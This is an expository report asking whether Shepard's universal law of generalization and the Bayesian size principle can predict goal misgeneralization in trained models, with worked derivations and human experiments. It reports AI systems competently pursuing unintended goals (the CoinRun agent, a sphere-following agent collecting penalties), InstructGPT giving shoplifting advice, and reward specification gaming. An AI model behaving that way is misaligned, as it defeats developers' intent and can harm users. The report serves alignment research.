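# Can psychological theories of similarity-based generalization predict how trained models extend learned goals?

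## The question, and what a learned goal is

Generalization is the use of past experience in new situations. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person bitten by a German Shepherd, who may grow uneasy around other large dogs but stay comfortable with a neighbour's chihuahua. Psychologists have studied generalization since Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell and then did so at similar sounds. Two psychological theories now describe mathematically how far a learned response should carry over. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they train a model in one set of situations and release it into others, where it may pursue something they did not intend.

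Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Several goals would have earned full reward on every training level: reaching the coin, reaching the end of the level, or moving right. The question is which of these goals the agent carries into new kinds of levels, and whether a theory of similarity could have predicted it.

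The same ambiguity also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both strategies fit the training data perfectly, but they produce different labels on adversarial code, where the engineer's label would be wrong.

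The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. The algorithm uses only the rewards, and nobody enters the goal itself. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It is commonly used on language models after they have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both methods to train language models towards traits such as cooperation or power-seeking. For fine-tuning, they supplied 50 sample answers that displayed the trait. For reinforcement learning, they had another model score each answer for the trait and used the score as the reward.

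A situation is out of distribution if the training data doesn't represent situations of its kind. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from one hospital's medical images and then has to read another hospital's. For language models, the term has to be defined relative to a particular dataset, because the text they are first trained on contains a little of almost everything. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) therefore counts a subject area as out of distribution if the smaller fine-tuning dataset does not represent it.

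### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

In this report, a learned goal is the outcome that a trained model's behaviour is best described as pursuing, judged by its choices in new situations. This definition follows *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). *Goal Misgeneralization* calls a model's behaviour in a setting consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to "desire" to pursue it.

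Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a stricter definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They reserve the phrase "internally-represented goals" for models that consistently choose actions by predicting whether those actions will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing models do this. This report doesn't need to settle that question, because the psychological theories also concern responses, and Taylor and colleagues likewise use "generalization" for the observable behaviour, whatever mechanism lies behind it.

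Under the behavioural definition, anyone can measure a learned goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, place their agents in mazes containing two objects, run 100 episodes for each pair, and count how often the agent reaches each object first. The agent's goals are then a table of preferences. However, the same behaviour may fit more than one description, so the strength of a claim about what a model has learned to pursue depends on which alternatives have been tested. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be heading right or heading for the wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to separate the two.

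Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the intended goal. Shah and colleagues require that the model still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new situation, and that its behaviour be consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this criterion for capability provisional.

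Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal version for reinforcement learning. They call the training reward *R* the intended objective, and the reward *R′* that the agent appears to maximize its behavioural objective. To decide whether the agent is maximizing anything, they take its path τ through the new environment and compare two explanations. On one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function. On the other, it comes from a "device", a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that nobody has optimized for anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by a prior plausibility η:

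p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Goal misgeneralization is the case where reward in the new environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. In a small grid world, the test worked as intended. It gave a policy that walked to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck elsewhere. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and a sensible prior over objectives is hard to specify. For CoinRun, the researchers used simpler counts of where the agent went.

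The definition by Shah and colleagues is looser but applies more widely, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In one of their cases, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples. Each had exactly two unknowns, written as letters, whose values the model had to ask for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was and then answered correctly. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

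### Two failures that resemble it

A model may also fail in a new situation because it no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its past rewards. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which would have scored around zero. This is why the literature treats misdirected competence as more dangerous than a loss of competence.

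The other related failure is a badly specified reward, where the feedback favours the wrong behaviour. Researchers call the result specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by the model's score on its training reward, which is high when the model exploits a flawed reward and low when its goal has misgeneralized.

Goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart from faulty feedback, because the difference depends on what the feedback actually was. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If the training questions were mostly innocent, then "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" would have earned the same ratings. But the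 raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the contrast as one between a flawed specification and an underspecified one. It adds that when several goals fit the training rewards, inductive biases determine which of them generalizes. An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a model and its training method, to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Knowing that such biases determine the outcome isn't enough to predict it, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal. A psychological theory of generalization can be read as a proposal about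 what the bias is.

One competing explanation, suggested in the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, is that training favours the simplest goal that succeeds. A simpler goal would constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so a larger share of possible parameter settings would implement it and training would be more likely to find one. This would explain a preference for "go to the end of the level" over "pick up the coin and go to the end" without any appeal to similarity. The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiment.

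### What a similarity theory has to supply

To predict anything about a trained model, a theory of this kind needs a space in which to measure distance, a curve for how generalization falls off with that distance, and a rule for combining several examples.

The space is the hardest part to obtain. The CoinRun agent learned with a coin at the right-hand end of the level. In the altered level, it can head for a coin in the middle, which differs from the learned case in position, or for the bare right-hand end, which differs in appearance. Which of them is nearer to the learned case depends on how much position and appearance count for this particular learner, and that cannot be determined from the game alone. Psychologists infer it from behaviour. They use multidimensional scaling to arrange stimuli as points on a map, so that stimuli which subjects treat alike lie close together. The result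 is a psychological space. For a neural network, researchers can also use the representation space, where they measure distances directly between the activations that different inputs produce. Experiments have to establish whether those distances govern what the network does in a new case.

A generalization gradient is the curve showing how strongly a learned response carries over as distance from the trained case grows. If the gradient is exponential, each further unit of distance removes the same proportion of what remains, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens. Nosofsky (1988) reported that his data on how people identify and categorize stimuli fitted a Gaussian curve better, one that starts out level, drops, and then flattens close to zero. The difference matters for predicting whether a bad habit will turn up in situations far from the trained case. For example, the curves e^(−d)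 and e^(−d²) are both at 37 per cent of full strength at a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 the exponential is still at about 14 per cent, while the Gaussian is below 2 per cent.

A theorist also needs a rule for combining examples, because models usually train on many. The theorist could draw a gradient around each example and add the gradients up, so that more examples of the same sort would make the response spread more strongly. Or the theorist could treat the examples as evidence about the extent of a single underlying category, so that many examples from a narrow range would suggest that the category is narrow too. The two rules can lead to opposite recommendations about adding training data.

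According to the first of the two psychological theories, Roger Shepard's, generalization falls off nearly exponentially with distance in the space that multidimensional scaling yields (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*). The curve follows from the assumption that the learner takes the trained case to belong to a consequential region, a set of cases that share its consequence, without knowing the region's location, size or shape. The theory also implies that the gradient should change as further examples reveal where the region lies. The second theory, the Bayesian account, gives an explicit rule for combining examples. Under its size principle, each example multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that fits the examples by one over the hypothesis's size, which favors smaller hypotheses. The Bayesian account can also handle categories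 that form no connected region in a similarity space, such as the even numbers. Neither theory supplies the space for a new kind of learner, so a researcher has to get it from elsewhere.

Similarity has another limit as an explanation. Taylor and colleagues distinguish similarity-based generalization from generalization by rule, and describe an experiment by Shanks and Darby in which the two lead to opposite predictions. Participants learned which foods caused an allergic reaction, alone or in pairs. The foods followed an unstated rule that a pair always had the opposite effect to its members. When asked about a new pair of foods that each caused a reaction alone, some participants judged by resemblance and predicted a reaction. Others had noticed the rule and predicted none, although everyone had seen the same training cases. Shepard's curve alone does not obviously account for rules. The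 Bayesian account can include them among its hypotheses, and some psychologists hold that following a rule is itself a form of similarity judgment, with attention fixed on one feature.

### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that AI models generalize "by similarity" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest claim often doesn't support the other two.

The weakest claim is that learned behaviour spreads more to nearer cases than to farther ones, with no estimate of how much more. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports a claim of this type for fine-tuned language models. In its experiments, a model learned a behaviour under a fixed system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The farther that prompt took the model from its default character, the less the behaviour showed up elsewhere. According to the paper, this distance only ranks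 training contexts by how narrowly a behaviour will spread, and does not give a calibrated estimate of how far it will go.

The second claim is that the fall-off is exponential, so a Gaussian or straight-line fall-off would refute it. This claim can be tested only if something else constrains the distances, such as a single map that must fit many pairs of cases at once. Otherwise, a theorist could make any steadily falling curve exponential by rescaling distance after seeing the results.

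The third claim is that the theory can predict, before training, which of several rival goals a model will pursue. This requires knowing the distances in advance and comparing the goals with each other. Even a correct gradient may not be enough, because if the coin and the end of the level are almost equally distant from the trained case, a small error in the map can reverse the forecast. Brown and Young state nearly the same problem, which is to predict an agent's choices in new mazes from a description of its training alone. Their method must first be fitted to other agents trained in the same kind of maze, which is easier than forecasting without such agents. For language models, Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how training on one trait would shift others, including forecasts based on correlations between traits in human personality. No single predictor dominated,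 and they conclude that generalization "remains hard to predict".

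## Why generalization should fall off exponentially with distance

Psychologists measured generalization gradients for decades without finding one shape that held across experiments. They usually plotted the strength of a response against a physical difference between stimuli, such as the wavelength of a light. The curves took many forms, and some rose again at larger distances, which no steadily falling function of physical distance can fit. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, notes that people generalize more between violet and red, at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, than between either of them and green. They also generalize more between two rectangles whose orientations differ by 90 degrees than between two that differ by slightly less. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) point out in a review of human and machine generalization that people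 generalize more between notes an octave apart than the difference in pitch alone would suggest.

In 1987 Shepard proposed measuring distance in a psychological space recovered from the subjects' own behaviour. The researcher first tabulates, for every pair of stimuli, how often subjects give one stimulus the response they learned for the other. A multidimensional scaling program then arranges the stimuli as points on a map so that the pairs subjects confuse more often lie closer together. The program uses only the order of the pairs, such as the fact that subjects confused red with orange more often than red with yellow, and not how much more often. The method therefore assumes that generalization falls with distance, but makes no assumption about the shape of the decline.

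An ordering can still reveal the shape of the curve, because a single map has to fit many pairs at once. Shepard applied the method to similarity data for 14 spectral colours. These form 91 pairs, but a flat map of 14 points has only 28 coordinates to adjust. The points fell close to a circle, with red and violet near each other, much like Newton's colour circle. When Shepard plotted similarity against distance on this map, an exponential curve fitted the data closely, with only its rate of decay adjusted. The same was true of data from pigeons that had learned to peck at a light of one colour. Shepard also found the pattern in people's responses to circles of different sizes, speech sounds and Morse code signals. Ken Cheng later found it in honeybees returning to a feeder that had moved.

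### Deriving the curve

Shepard explains generalization as an inference. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar fruit and falls ill. It can easily see that the next fruit is a little redder and smaller, but it doesn't know whether the two fruits are of the same kind, and so whether the second will also make it ill. Shepard therefore describes generalization as a decision that two distinguishable things probably share a consequence, "not a failure of discrimination". The fruits that cause illness form the consequential region, and the animal knows only one point in it.

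In one dimension, the region is an interval. Suppose that it has length *s* and contains the trained point, and that every position consistent with this is equally likely. Consider a new point at distance *d*. If *d* is greater than *s*, the interval can't contain both points. Otherwise, of all the positions that cover the trained point, the fraction that also cover the new one is

1 − d/s.

For example, an interval of length 4 that covers the trained point has a three in four chance of also covering a point at distance 1.

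The learner doesn't know *s*, so it has to average over the possible sizes, weighting each by its plausibility. Take the density

p(s) = m² s e^(−ms),

where *m* is a positive number and the average size is 2/*m*. Only sizes above *d* contribute, so the strength of generalization to distance *d* is

g(d) = ∫ from d to ∞ of m² s e^(−ms) (1 − d/s) ds = ∫ from d to ∞ of m² (s − d) e^(−ms) ds.

Now write *u* for *s* − *d*, the amount by which the region's size exceeds the distance. The factor e^(−md) comes out of the integral:

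g(d) = e^(−md) × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of m² u e^(−mu) du = e^(−md),

because the remaining integral equals 1. The result is exactly exponential, and with *m* = 1 it is the curve e^(−d).

The density has a justification independent of the answer it produces. If a learner knows only the average size of regions, the density that assumes the least beyond that (the "maximum entropy" choice) is m e^(−ms). A region's chance of containing any given point is proportional to its size, so once the learner knows that the region contains the trained point, it should multiply the density by *s*. Rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives m² s e^(−ms).

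The shape of the curve depends on beliefs about size. The table below shows the strength of generalization under four distributions of size, each with an average of 2.

| Sizes the learner considers possible | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 4, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Density s e^(−s), as in the derivation | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
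| Density 2/s³, for sizes above 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

For regions of any one size *s*, the chance of covering the new point falls in a straight line as the distance *d* grows, reaching zero when *d* equals *s*. The line is steep for small regions and shallow for large ones, and only the large regions can still cover the point at larger distances. The average over all sizes therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens. (Psychologists often call such a curve concave, while mathematicians call it convex.) Shepard states that this shape follows for any distribution of sizes with a finite average, and that any reasonable choice of distribution makes the curve approximately exponential. No distribution of sizes can produce a curve that starts out level, as a Gaussian does.

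The table also shows that the result is fragile far from the trained case. The bottom three rows roughly agree near the trained case, but at a distance of 10 the last row is about 70 times as high as the one above it, because it gives very large regions more weight. Predicting whether a learned behaviour will appear in situations very unlike training depends on this far end of the curve, where the learner's beliefs about large regions matter most.

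Shepard extends the argument to several dimensions. Generalization still falls off exponentially with distance, but the right measure of distance depends on the regions. If regions that are long in one dimension tend to be long in the others, the right measure is ordinary straight-line distance. If a region's lengths in different dimensions are unrelated, it is "city-block" distance, the sum of the differences along each dimension. The argument also works for things that differ only in discrete features, where distance is the number of features that differ, or a weighted sum if some features count for more.

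### Other routes to an exponential

Three later derivations reach the same curve without consequential regions. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, object that points in a space are too simple to represent a sentence or the plot of *Hamlet*. They replace spatial distance with the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of either item into a description of the other. A photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, but a very short program converts one into the other, so they are close by this measure.

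Chater and Vitányi's argument rests on a link between probability and code length. If a computable process gives a certain response to a stimulus with probability *p*, then a program with access to that process can specify the response in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. The shortest program leading from stimulus to response can't be much longer than this, so if it is long, the probability must be low. Each extra bit of distance halves the upper limit on the probability of confusion. For randomly chosen items, the probability that the exponential law holds approaches one. The only substantial assumption is that confusion probabilities are computable. However, no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, and they call the measure an ideal that ignores the limits on a mind's processing capacity.

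*Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims, 2018) treats perception as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. It assumes that perception keeps the average loss from errors as low as this capacity permits, where the loss *L(x,y)* measures how bad it is to mistake *x* for *y*. If the loss is the same in both directions and zero for correct perception, information theory implies that the strength of generalization between *x* and *y* is e^(sL(x,y)), where *s* is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity.

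This account makes predictions that Shepard's does not. In one experiment, people identified spoken consonants through six levels of noise. Sims used the amount of information that got through at each level to predict how steep the gradient would be, and the observed slopes were close to the predictions. In another, people judged the loudness of tones and lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates. The penalties inferred from their errors were also larger for overestimates. Sims also found an exponential gradient in JPEG, the image compression format, by counting how often it replaced one pixel value with another.

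Sims's main comparison, which covered nine sets of human data, is weaker evidence than the noise experiment because he estimated the loss L for each error from the same confusions that the curve then had to fit. His law is also exponential in loss, which need not be the same as distance. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, as JPEG's squared error does, then e^(sL) is a Gaussian in distance.

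The shortest derivation is in Frank's *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (2018). A scale is shift-invariant if adding a constant to every reading changes nothing of substance. In *The Price equation program* (2018), Frank argues that any reasonable perceptual scale has this property, and that it is enough to produce the exponential. If the starting point doesn't matter, the curve beyond any distance *a* must be a scaled-down copy of the whole curve. If g(d) is the strength of generalization at distance *d*, and full strength is 1, then g(a + d) = g(a) × g(d). The only continuous, decreasing curves with this property are exponentials. But the argument doesn't identify the scale. *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances* (2016) connects squared scales with situations where rotation makes no difference, and an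 exponential in squared distance is again a Gaussian.

Each of the four derivations yields an exponential in its own measure of distance: position relative to possible regions, program length, the penalty for an error, or a reading on a shift-invariant scale. Two cases may be close on one measure and far apart on another, so the derivations' agreement on the curve is less informative than it looks. They also explain different things. Chater and Vitányi, like Sims, explain confusion between stimuli, and they describe generalization from past cases to future ones as a separate and much harder problem. An agent that runs to a bare wall where a coin used to be need not have mistaken the wall for a coin. Shepard's derivation is the closest of the four to the problem of learned goals because it concerns cases that the learner can tell apart.

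### Evidence from people, and the Gaussian exceptions

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 images in each set. The researchers analysed 605,019 judgments. In 214,200 of these, people rated how similar two images were. In the rest, people read that the animal, fruit or vegetable in one image had a fictitious enzyme, and rated how likely the one in the other image was to have it too. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to make a four-dimensional map from each set of ratings, then compared several curves relating the ratings to distance on the map.

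The exponential fitted better than a straight line in all six cases. For similarity, it explained 85 per cent of the variance for animals, 58 per cent for fruits and 65 per cent for vegetables, 7 to 14 percentage points more than the straight line. For the enzyme question, which is closer to what Shepard meant by generalization, the figures were 52, 32 and 20 per cent, and the advantage was only about 2 points. Much of the unexplained variance was noise. Two random halves of the vegetable ratings for the enzyme question correlated at only 0.19.

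The evidence that the gradient is steep and then flat is stronger than the evidence that it is exponential. A quadratic curve fit about as well as the exponential and bent the same way in every case. A far more flexible curve barely improved the fit. Marjieh and colleagues did not test a Gaussian. They also allowed their exponential to level off above zero, whereas Shepard's formula falls to zero. For the enzyme question, their curve levelled off at 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables. This departure from Shepard's formula may reflect the question, since people could reasonably suspect that even very different vegetables share an enzyme.

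Similarity ratings and answers to the enzyme question correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise lowers these correlations, but they suggest that a map built from similarity ratings would predict only imperfectly what people infer about a hidden property. Marjieh and colleagues leave to future work the question of which features people rely on for each task.

Many other data sets from identification tasks, in which people learn a separate response to each of several stimuli, also fit a Gaussian better than an exponential. Chater and Vitányi, who point to these data sets, tentatively suggest that the Gaussian appears when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and the exponential when they don't. Perceptual noise could produce this pattern. If a stimulus seems to be in a slightly different place each time, two stimuli that are very close together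 are almost interchangeable, which rounds off the sharp peak of the exponential. Shepard responded to the exceptions similarly, arguing that Nosofsky's tasks tested where individual stimuli lie in psychological space, whereas his own theory concerns the extent of a region.

### What the law leaves open

Even an exactly exponential curve can't give a forecast without a rate of decay. In Shepard's theory, that rate depends only on the average size the learner expects consequential regions to have. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (Howard and Shankar, 2016) describes this expectation as a prior choice of scale. Shepard's theory doesn't specify what a particular learner should expect, and people differ widely in how far they generalize. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* reports two experiments on how far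 learned fear spreads to other stimuli. Five per cent of participants in one experiment and 7.5 per cent in the other responded to the most different stimulus at least 70 per cent as strongly as to the trained one.

The choice of dimensions is a bigger gap. In 1986 Nosofsky proposed a model of categorization in which each dimension of psychological space has an attention weight. In its city-block form, the distance between items *i* and *j* is

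d(i, j) = c × Σ_k w_k |x_ik − x_jk|,

where x_ik is the position of item *i* on dimension *k*, the weights w_k add up to 1, and *c* sets the overall sensitivity. Raising a weight stretches the map along that dimension, so that differences there count for more. Nosofsky found that a single map of simple shapes could account for how people sorted them under different category rules, once he let the weights change with the rule. He suggested that people shift their attention towards the dimensions that best separate the categories they are learning.

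The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a more radical difficulty in 1972, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so to call them similar says almost nothing until one specifies in what respect. Goodman gave the example of luggage at an airport. An onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. On this view, the respect does all the explanatory work, and the word "similar" adds nothing to it. Attention weights make the objection precise but don't answer it, because a theorist who can choose the weights freely can make almost any two items close. (Amos Tversky's separate objections to treating similarity as a distance belong with the Bayesian account.)

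Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). They accepted that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that these respects are not arbitrary, because the process of comparison helps determine them. When comparing two things, people line up the parts and attend to the features that correspond. In one demonstration, people interpreted the features of an ambiguous drawing differently depending on which other drawing they compared it with. If such effects are systematic, psychologists can study and predict them. Similarity then remains useful as an explanation, although it no longer has a fixed value for each pair of items.

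Shepard's theory contains a different reply, that natural selection has already chosen the respects in which things count as similar. If an animal's psychological space stretched the important kinds of things in some direction, the animal would generalize too much or too little in that direction and would tend to lose out to animals with a better space. Chater and Vitányi avoid the choice, because their distance is short whenever any computable relation makes two items close. A researcher can't use either reply to work out which dimensions matter to a learner that did not evolve and has limited capacity. Thalmann and Schulz describe working out which aspects of a task are relevant as the first stage of human generalization, and say that psychologists know too little about how people do it. They give the example of a neural network that might recognize cows by the green background in its training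 pictures. Whether a photograph of a cow on a beach is close to those pictures depends on whether the animal or the background counts.

The CoinRun agent has the same problem with goals. In the altered level, the coin differs from the trained outcome only in position, and the bare wall at the end differs only in appearance. Suppose each difference is one unit, *c* is 2, position has weight *w*, and appearance has weight 1 − *w*. The learned response then carries over to the coin with strength e^(−2w) and to the wall with strength e^(−2(1−w)).

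If *w* is 0.5, both strengths are 0.37 and the theory predicts no preference. If *w* is 0.7, it predicts that the agent prefers the wall, by 0.55 to 0.25, and if *w* is 0.3, it predicts a preference for the coin by the same margin. A Gaussian, or any other curve that falls steadily with distance, would change the margins but not the preferred goal, which in this example depends only on the weights.

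The training levels can't determine the weights either. Nosofsky suggested that learners attend to whatever best separates the categories, but the coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well. Langosco and colleagues' agent generally ran to the end, so a theorist could conclude afterwards that position had outweighed appearance, but could have explained the opposite result just as easily. To predict the choice in advance, the theorist would have to estimate the weights from something else, such as the agent's behaviour in other levels or the distances inside its network. Thalmann and Schulz report that practice makes people's mental representations more precise, so that the same physical difference becomes a larger psychological one. If training changes a model's representations in a similar way, estimates made before training could be wrong by the end of it.

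## How several examples narrow a generalization: the size principle

Shepard's formula covers generalization from a single example, but most learners see many. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his theory to any number of examples. Their learner, like Shepard's, knows that some cases share a consequence and has to work out which others do. It considers many hypotheses, each of which is a possible set of all the cases with that consequence. A hypothesis may be an interval on a scale, as in Shepard's derivation, or a scattered set such as the even numbers.

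Each hypothesis *h* starts with a prior probability p(h), its plausibility before any examples. After *n* examples, the learner rejects every hypothesis that leaves one of them out and gives each of the others the weight

p(h) × (1/|h|)^n,

where |h| is the hypothesis's size, the number of cases it contains. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into posterior probabilities. The strength of generalization to a new case is the combined posterior probability of all the hypotheses that contain it.

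The factor 1/|h| assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples are drawn at random from the concept itself. Each member of a set of 50 then has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn, and each member of a set of 6 has a 1 in 6 chance. An example that fits both sets is therefore more likely under the smaller one, and each further example that fits both multiplies this advantage. This is the size principle. It does not hold under weak sampling, where cases turn up regardless of the concept and the learner then finds out whether they belong to it. The factor is then the same for all hypotheses that fit the examples, whatever their size.

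Training data for AI models can resemble either strong or weak sampling. Hunter and colleagues' fine-tuning examples all displayed the desired trait, which resembles strong sampling. Their reinforcement learning runs are closer to weak sampling because they scored whatever answers the model produced. These comparisons don't establish whether a network's training responds to that difference.

### The number game

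Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* tests the account with a game about whole numbers up to 100. A computer program accepts some of the numbers, such as the odd ones. The player sees a few numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose the player sees 2, 8, 16 and 64. The set "powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6 members, and "even numbers up to 100" has 50. Both contain all four examples, but the ratio of their likelihoods is

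(1/6)^4 ÷ (1/50)^4 = (50/6)^4 ≈ 4,800.

The examples are consistent with a program that accepts every even number, but four random picks from the even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

The prior can offset this ratio. A player might consider only these two hypotheses and initially find "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two". After seeing 16 alone, this player would give 10 a 0.55 probability of being acceptable. The probability falls to 0.13 after a second power of two and to 0.002 after a fourth. Under weak sampling the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.91 however many powers of two appear.

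The prior must also keep the learner from generalizing too little. The hypothesis "powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four examples, and the size principle favours it over all six powers of two by a factor of (6/4)^4, or about 5. Players ignore it because it seems contrived. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out that a learner who found every possible set equally plausible would never generalize at all, because the best hypothesis would always contain only the examples.

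Eight people played Tenenbaum's game, rating 30 test numbers on each trial. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, but rated numbers that resembled 16 in some way slightly higher, such as 8 over 9 and 17 over 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below 0.5 two or three places beyond the largest and smallest.

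The Bayesian model reproduced all three patterns. Its hypotheses included mathematical sets and intervals of neighbouring numbers, and it accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in the ratings. That figure fell to 74 per cent without the size principle, and to 47 per cent when the model used only the smallest fitting hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. On this account, generalization looks like similarity when many hypotheses of comparable size remain, and like a rule when one of them dominates. The instructions told players that the examples were picked at random from the concept, so the experiment supports the size principle for people who have reason to assume strong sampling. It doesn't show what people assume by default.

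### Shepard's curve as the one-example case

The same calculation works for intervals on a line. Suppose *n* examples span a range *r*, and the new case lies at distance *d* beyond the outermost example. An interval of length *s* can cover all the examples in a number of positions proportional to *s* − *r*, and the new case as well in a number proportional to *s* − *r* − *d*. If f(s) is the prior density of lengths, the strength of generalization is

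g(d) = [∫ from r + d to ∞ of f(s) s^(−n) (s − r − d) ds] ÷ [∫ from r to ∞ of f(s) s^(−n) (s − r) ds].

With one example, *n* is 1 and *r* is 0, and the expression reduces to Shepard's average of 1 − d/s over the possible sizes. The density f(s) = s e^(−s) then gives e^(−d), as before. Under weak sampling, the factor s^(−n) disappears, and the density e^(−s) gives the same curve. We therefore can't tell from a single example which sampling assumption a learner is making, because a different prior can always produce the same curve under the other assumption.

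Further examples separate the two learners. The table shows how strongly each of them generalizes to a case one unit beyond the outermost example.

| Number of examples | Range they span | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Under strong sampling, more examples within the same range make generalization beyond it weaker, while a wider range makes it stronger. Under weak sampling, extra examples within a range never matter, whatever the prior. (With this particular prior, the range doesn't matter either.)

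If a learner instead adds up a separate generalization gradient around each example, every extra example strengthens the response outside the range the examples cover. A developer who wants to keep a trained behaviour within narrow limits should avoid adding examples from inside those limits if the model learns this way, but adding them would help if the model follows the size principle.

### Do people narrow their generalizations?

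The best-known test comes from experiments on word learning, in which Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults pictures of objects with invented names and asked them to pick out the other objects with the same name from a set of 24. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", a participant might pick only Dalmatians, or all the dogs. Across animals, vegetables and vehicles, participants who had seen one example chose 76 per cent of the available matches at the broader level, such as dogs of other breeds. They chose only 16 per cent after three near-identical examples, such as three Dalmatians, and 91 per cent after three varied examples, such as dogs of three different breeds.

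A learner that only tracks which features accompany a word would have no reason to narrow its guess from dogs to Dalmatians, because every Dalmatian it sees has the features of both. To rule out an effect of hearing the word more often, Xu and Tenenbaum tested 36 children aged three and four. They named a single object three times for one group and three similar objects once each for the other. The first group extended the word to 40 per cent of the broader matches, and the second group extended it to 6 per cent.

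In 2011 Spencer and colleagues reported that the effect reversed when people saw the three examples one after another. They attributed the original result to the ease of comparing objects side by side. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the disagreement to the order of the trials instead. They ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying trial order, the timing of the examples and two other details of the procedure. In two exact replications of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure, the effect was large (1.27 and 1.2 standard deviations). It was just as large when people saw the examples one after another, if the one-example trials came first. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared or reversed.

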